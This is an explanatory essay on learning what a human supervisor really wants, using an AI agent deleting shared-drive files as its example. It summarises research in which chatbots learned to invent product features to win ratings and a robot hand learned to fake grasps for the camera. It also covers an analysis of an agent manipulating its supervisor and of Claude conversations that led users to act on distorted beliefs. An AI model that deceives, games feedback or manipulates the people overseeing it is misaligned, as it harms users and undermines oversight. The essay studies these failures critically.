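A supervisor's approvals could differ from what they want even if their written answers perfectly predicted their live decisions and they read every file name before answering. They might wrongly believe that a folder has a backup. They might know exactly what the agent will delete but misjudge the results, like the supervisor who couldn't foresee the auditor's request. Or they might understand all of this and still act against their own values, for instance by approving a deletion to avoid an argument.

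### Feedback before and after the results

People usually rate an AI system's advice before they experience the results. Their rating depends on how well they expect things to turn out, and the advice itself affects that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this foresight-based feedback with feedback that people give in hindsight.

Their main test was an online shop with a chatbot. Each scenario offered three versions of a product, such as a television, with different prices and features. The chatbot could see all the details. The customer couldn't see the features and had one strict requirement, such as 8K resolution. The researchers scored the customer's actual benefit as follows:

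- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1;
- buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, a customer who buys it scores 1, and one who pays $1,860 for another 8K set scores 0.77.

To collect training data, the researchers had a language model play the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it gave this preference straight after deciding. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the product it had chosen met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train small chatbots. The results for one of these, based on Llama-2-7B, were:

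| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable and were very satisfied with the service. The chatbot had learned to make up product features. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its product information listed no resolution for that television. The version trained with hindsight correctly recommended a $1,438 television.

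Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, this time based on Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

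| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the results | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the results | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, that rating did not correlate significantly with actual benefit.

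The television purchases were simulated, and the researchers assigned the requirements. This let them measure benefit exactly, but few of an office agent's actions are as easy to score as a shop scenario with one strict requirement and a result within minutes. The chatbots were also small even for 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

Evidence from everyday use is more limited. In the field study in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, eight people used language models for two weeks and rated 71 conversations both immediately and later. Only the trust ratings changed significantly, mostly downwards (*p* = 0.045). That could be chance, since the study had so few people and tested several qualities. The participants' reasons for changing their ratings are more informative. Some had run the code and seen what it did, and others had checked a claim.

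*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that the single-session comparisons used in ordinary training favour responses that feel supportive at the time, often because they agree with the user.

### Simulating the results before asking

A supervisor has to approve or reject an irreversible deletion before seeing its real results. Liang and colleagues' method uses a model of the world to simulate the likely results and shows them to the person giving feedback. On the shared drive, a simulation might show a colleague opening the folder of interview recordings in week six and finding it empty, and the supervisor would consider that when judging the deletion.

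This saves the supervisor from having to forecast. It also removes the agent's incentive to make the supervisor too optimistic. Let *s* be a possible state of the world and *U*(*s*) the benefit of the action in that state. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability the supervisor gives to *s* after hearing from the agent, and *w*(*s*) the probability the world model gives it. Then:

> value in foresight = Σ *b*(*s*) · *U*(*s*)
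>
> expected value in simulated hindsight = Σ *w*(*s*) · *U*(*s*)

The agent's message can change *b*, but it can't change *w* if the world model never receives the message.

Suppose deleting a folder is worth 10 if nobody needs it and −50 if somebody does, and the true chance that somebody does is 30%. A supervisor who knows these figures would value the deletion at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −8. A soothing message that lowers their estimate of the chance to 5% raises their valuation to 7, so an agent trained on immediate feedback learns to send such messages. If the supervisor instead rates the deletion after seeing simulated results, the average rating stays at −8 whatever the agent writes.

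Now suppose the simulation is wrong and puts the chance at 10%. The deletion looks worth 4 on average, so the supervisor may approve something harmful. The agent still gains nothing from the soothing message. Simulation protects against persuasion even when inaccurate, but its errors can mislead the supervisor. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own, weaker model to simulate results, the actual benefit in the first table fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

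That test doesn't show what happens when a simulator consistently misses the same kind of problem. If it never predicts that anyone will need an old folder, the supervisor sees a good result every time, and training rewards the agent for deleting old folders. The world model also must not receive the agent's wording as input, or hidden signals in that wording could influence the approval, as they did in MONA's loan experiment.

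A simulation can also mislead by leaving things out. One chatbot trained with partial hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model also had them. The customer would learn only that the $950 machine met the requirement, and would have no reason to complain about the wasted $180. Likewise, a supervisor who sees only the results of deleting files won't learn that archiving them would have freed the same space.

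The simulation also has to end somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* steps changes the estimated difference between two options by at most

> *γ*^(*N* + 1) · (best reward per step − worst reward per step) / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the discount on later rewards. If each step is a month, *γ* is 0.9 and rewards vary by 1 point a month, two options can differ by at most 10 points in total. A three-month simulation could be wrong by up to 6.6 of them, and a two-year simulation by 0.7. An auditor who arrives in the spring may fall outside the shorter one.

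Later events can reveal a simulator's mistakes. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It adds that results the user couldn't see may show up later, for example as a returned item or a cancelled booking. On the shared drive, the equivalent would be a request to restore a folder.

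### What the supervisor believed the agent did

Simulated results don't help much if the supervisor is mistaken about the action itself. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball, so people gave it good feedback. A system that links this feedback to what the hand did learns to put the hand between the camera and the ball.

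Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attaching the feedback to what the person believed the hand did. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball", and assume that the person gives each feature a weight. Then:

> true value = Σ (actual amount of each feature) × (its weight)
>
> feedback = Σ (believed amount of each feature) × (its weight)

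If the system knows the person's beliefs, it can use the second equation to find the weights and put them into the first. Here is an illustration with two clips of a hand that never touches the ball:

| Clip | What the hand did | What the supervisor believed | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed from the front | Hovered | Grasped the ball | 10 |
| Filmed from the side | Hovered | Hovered | 0 |

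In the front view, the supervisor believed the hand was grasping, so the score of 10 implies that grasping is worth 10, even though no grasp took place. Taken at face value, the score would imply that hovering is worth 10, but it gives no information about hovering. Hovering could be worth −5 or 50 to the supervisor, and if it is worth 50, the agent should hover. The side view settles this, because there the supervisor saw the gap and gave the hovering hand 0.

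Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean the uncertainty that remains after all the feedback. They prove that it disappears if the feature combinations the supervisor believed they saw can be scaled and then added or subtracted to produce the feature combinations of every possible behaviour. This can happen even if the supervisor was wrong about some of the clips.

Their example about computer code shows how approval can fail to track what the supervisor wants. An evaluator judges samples of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Because the evaluator never knowingly judges a hole, a reward function that gives extra points for security holes fits all the feedback. Adding one sample with a hole the evaluator notices solves the problem. If the evaluator gives 5 to plain working code and −3 to working code with a visible hole, then a hole is worth −8, and the system can apply that weight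 to the hole the evaluator missed.

If a supervisor approves deleting a folder because they wrongly believe it has a backup, their approval doesn't cover deleting a folder without one. An agent that knows about both the mistaken belief and the missing backup should tell the supervisor there is no backup before it acts.

The method depends on knowing what the supervisor believed. If the system wrongly assumes that the supervisor noticed the gap between the hand and the ball, it will again conclude that they like hovering. Lang and Forré accept that exact models of people's beliefs are unrealistic. They show that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the exact one could. The broader model may leave more ambiguity, however, and so require more feedback. For future experiments, they propose building one from the internal representations of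 a large AI model, which may already contain the features people think in.

### Preferences and errors

A supervisor who has the facts and foresees the results can still choose something they don't want. To correct for this, an agent would have to work out which approvals express the supervisor's preferences and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't do this from behaviour alone.

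They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into choices and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's behaviour, *π*:

> *π* = *p*(*R*)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent knows the person's policy *π* completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even then, for every possible reward function *R*, some planner *p* yields exactly *π*, because a planner can produce *π* whatever the person wants.

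Suppose a supervisor refuses to delete old project folders from Monday to Thursday but approves on Friday afternoons. Two explanations fit:

| | Weekly tidying | Friday fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor wants | To keep the folders during the week and clear them before the weekend | To keep the folders |
| How the supervisor decides | Well, every day | Well, until they are tired on Friday and approve whatever comes up |
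| Monday to Thursday | Refuses | Refuses |
| Friday afternoon | Approves | Approves |
| What serves them on Friday | Deleting the folders | Keeping the folders |

Observing more of a supervisor's approvals won't show which of two theories about what the supervisor wants is right if both predict the same approvals. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no amount of data changes their relative probability.

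When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and argue that preferring simpler explanations still doesn't show what a person wants. Any explanation of the person's behaviour has a mirror image, in which they want the opposite and always pick what is worst by their own standards. The mirror image needs only two extra minus signs, so its program is barely longer. Under a common rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs take three bits, the sensible explanation is favoured by only eight to one, and no observation can improve those odds because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

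Some explanations are simple because they are empty, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just follows *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without a proof, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, since it has to record which habits are errors and how large each error is. A person's real motives might still be the shortest explanation of what they do, but the mirror image would be only slightly longer.

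People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, because they rely on more than behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some further "normative assumptions", and that developers would have to give these to an AI system. For the supervisor above, two ordinary ones are enough: wishes about old files rarely depend on the day of the week, and tired people approve things they would otherwise refuse. With these assumptions, people attribute the Friday approvals to fatigue and don't consider the mirror-image explanation.

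So an agent can learn preferences only with assumptions that someone has to choose, and reasonable assumptions can conflict. The assumption that people want what they repeatedly choose is also plausible, and it favours weekly tidying. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that intuitions about rationality differ between cultures, and that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

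Knowing how someone reached a decision can further narrow down what they want. In the paper's example, Alice calls a bet from Bob at poker. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but anyone who could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which she wanted.

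An approval system's log provides a modest version of this evidence. It can show whether the supervisor opened the list of folders and how long they spent on it. If they open it every Monday but click yes within two seconds on Fridays, fatigue becomes the better explanation. This still assumes that people's choices match their wishes better when they look first, but few supervisors would dispute that about themselves.

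### Approvals the supervisor will regret

Suppose the supervisor approves a deletion that the agent expects them to regret. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) supports giving weight to the supervisor's later judgement. One of its requirements, reflective endorsement, is that a person should still support a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end of a chosen period. People can regret what satisfied them at first and come to value something that felt like a sacrifice. The later judgement is also better informed, because the supervisor has seen the results by then.

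One reason to follow the approval is that the agent can be wrong about what the supervisor will regret. Suppose the supervisor will regret 10 of every 100 approvals. The agent correctly predicts 8 of these and wrongly predicts regret for 9 of the other 90. If it refuses to act on all 17, most of its refusals are mistakes. If it instead explains its concern and asks again, the supervisor answers 17 more questions but keeps control of every decision.

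Explaining also resolves many disagreements. If the agent expects the supervisor to regret approving an action because a backup is missing, it can tell them, and they will probably change their answer. The hard cases are when the supervisor knows everything the agent knows and still says yes. People sometimes knowingly accept a risk and regret it when they lose, but that doesn't make the decision wrong. The agent has good reason to respect that choice if the supervisor would bear the loss, but less reason if a colleague who wasn't consulted would.

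In the reverse case, the supervisor refuses a clean-up that the agent expects them to welcome afterwards. The argument for going ahead is that the supervisor would be better off by their own later standards. An agent following *Policy Alignment* would not do the clean-up, because it judges plans by the supervisor's present beliefs.

A stronger reason to hold back is that the action itself may produce the supervisor's later approval. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the change lasts. But if one conversation can shift a preference, an agent can't treat later approval as independent evidence that it was right to act.

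Armstrong and Mindermann show how an agent could choose to manipulate its supervisor even when it doubts that the result is what the supervisor really wants. In their example, leaving the supervisor alone is worth 5. The agent could instead manipulate them into wanting nothing but an empty drive, which is easy to provide. Manipulation would be worth 200 if this new wish counted as their real preference, and 4 if their original wishes did. The agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the new wish counts, but manipulation is still worth 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 4 = 5.96, which is more than 5.

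Even an agent that is certain of the supervisor's original wishes has a motive to interfere, because the supervisor makes mistakes and the agent could satisfy those wishes better by taking over the decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include self-determination, which most people would want to protect here.

A lack of regret is also weak evidence that an action was good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed and appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships. Most kept believing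 them and expressed no regret. An agent that aimed only to avoid regret would count the second group as successes.

The researchers found signs of regretted or otherwise inauthentic actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of actions based on distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret something often don't go back to the chatbot to say so.

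The answer can also depend on when the supervisor judges the action. A supervisor might regret a deletion in April, when the auditor calls, and be glad of it by December because the drive has stayed usable. *Constructive Alignment* uses a single fixed date for simplicity. It mentions alternatives, such as requiring support throughout a period, but someone still has to choose the period.

For the shared drive, the agent can often avoid choosing. If it respects a refusal that the supervisor later regrets, it can usually delete the files then. If the supervisor approves the deletion but the agent expects them to regret it, the agent can suggest archiving the files for a few months and deleting them only if nobody asks for them.
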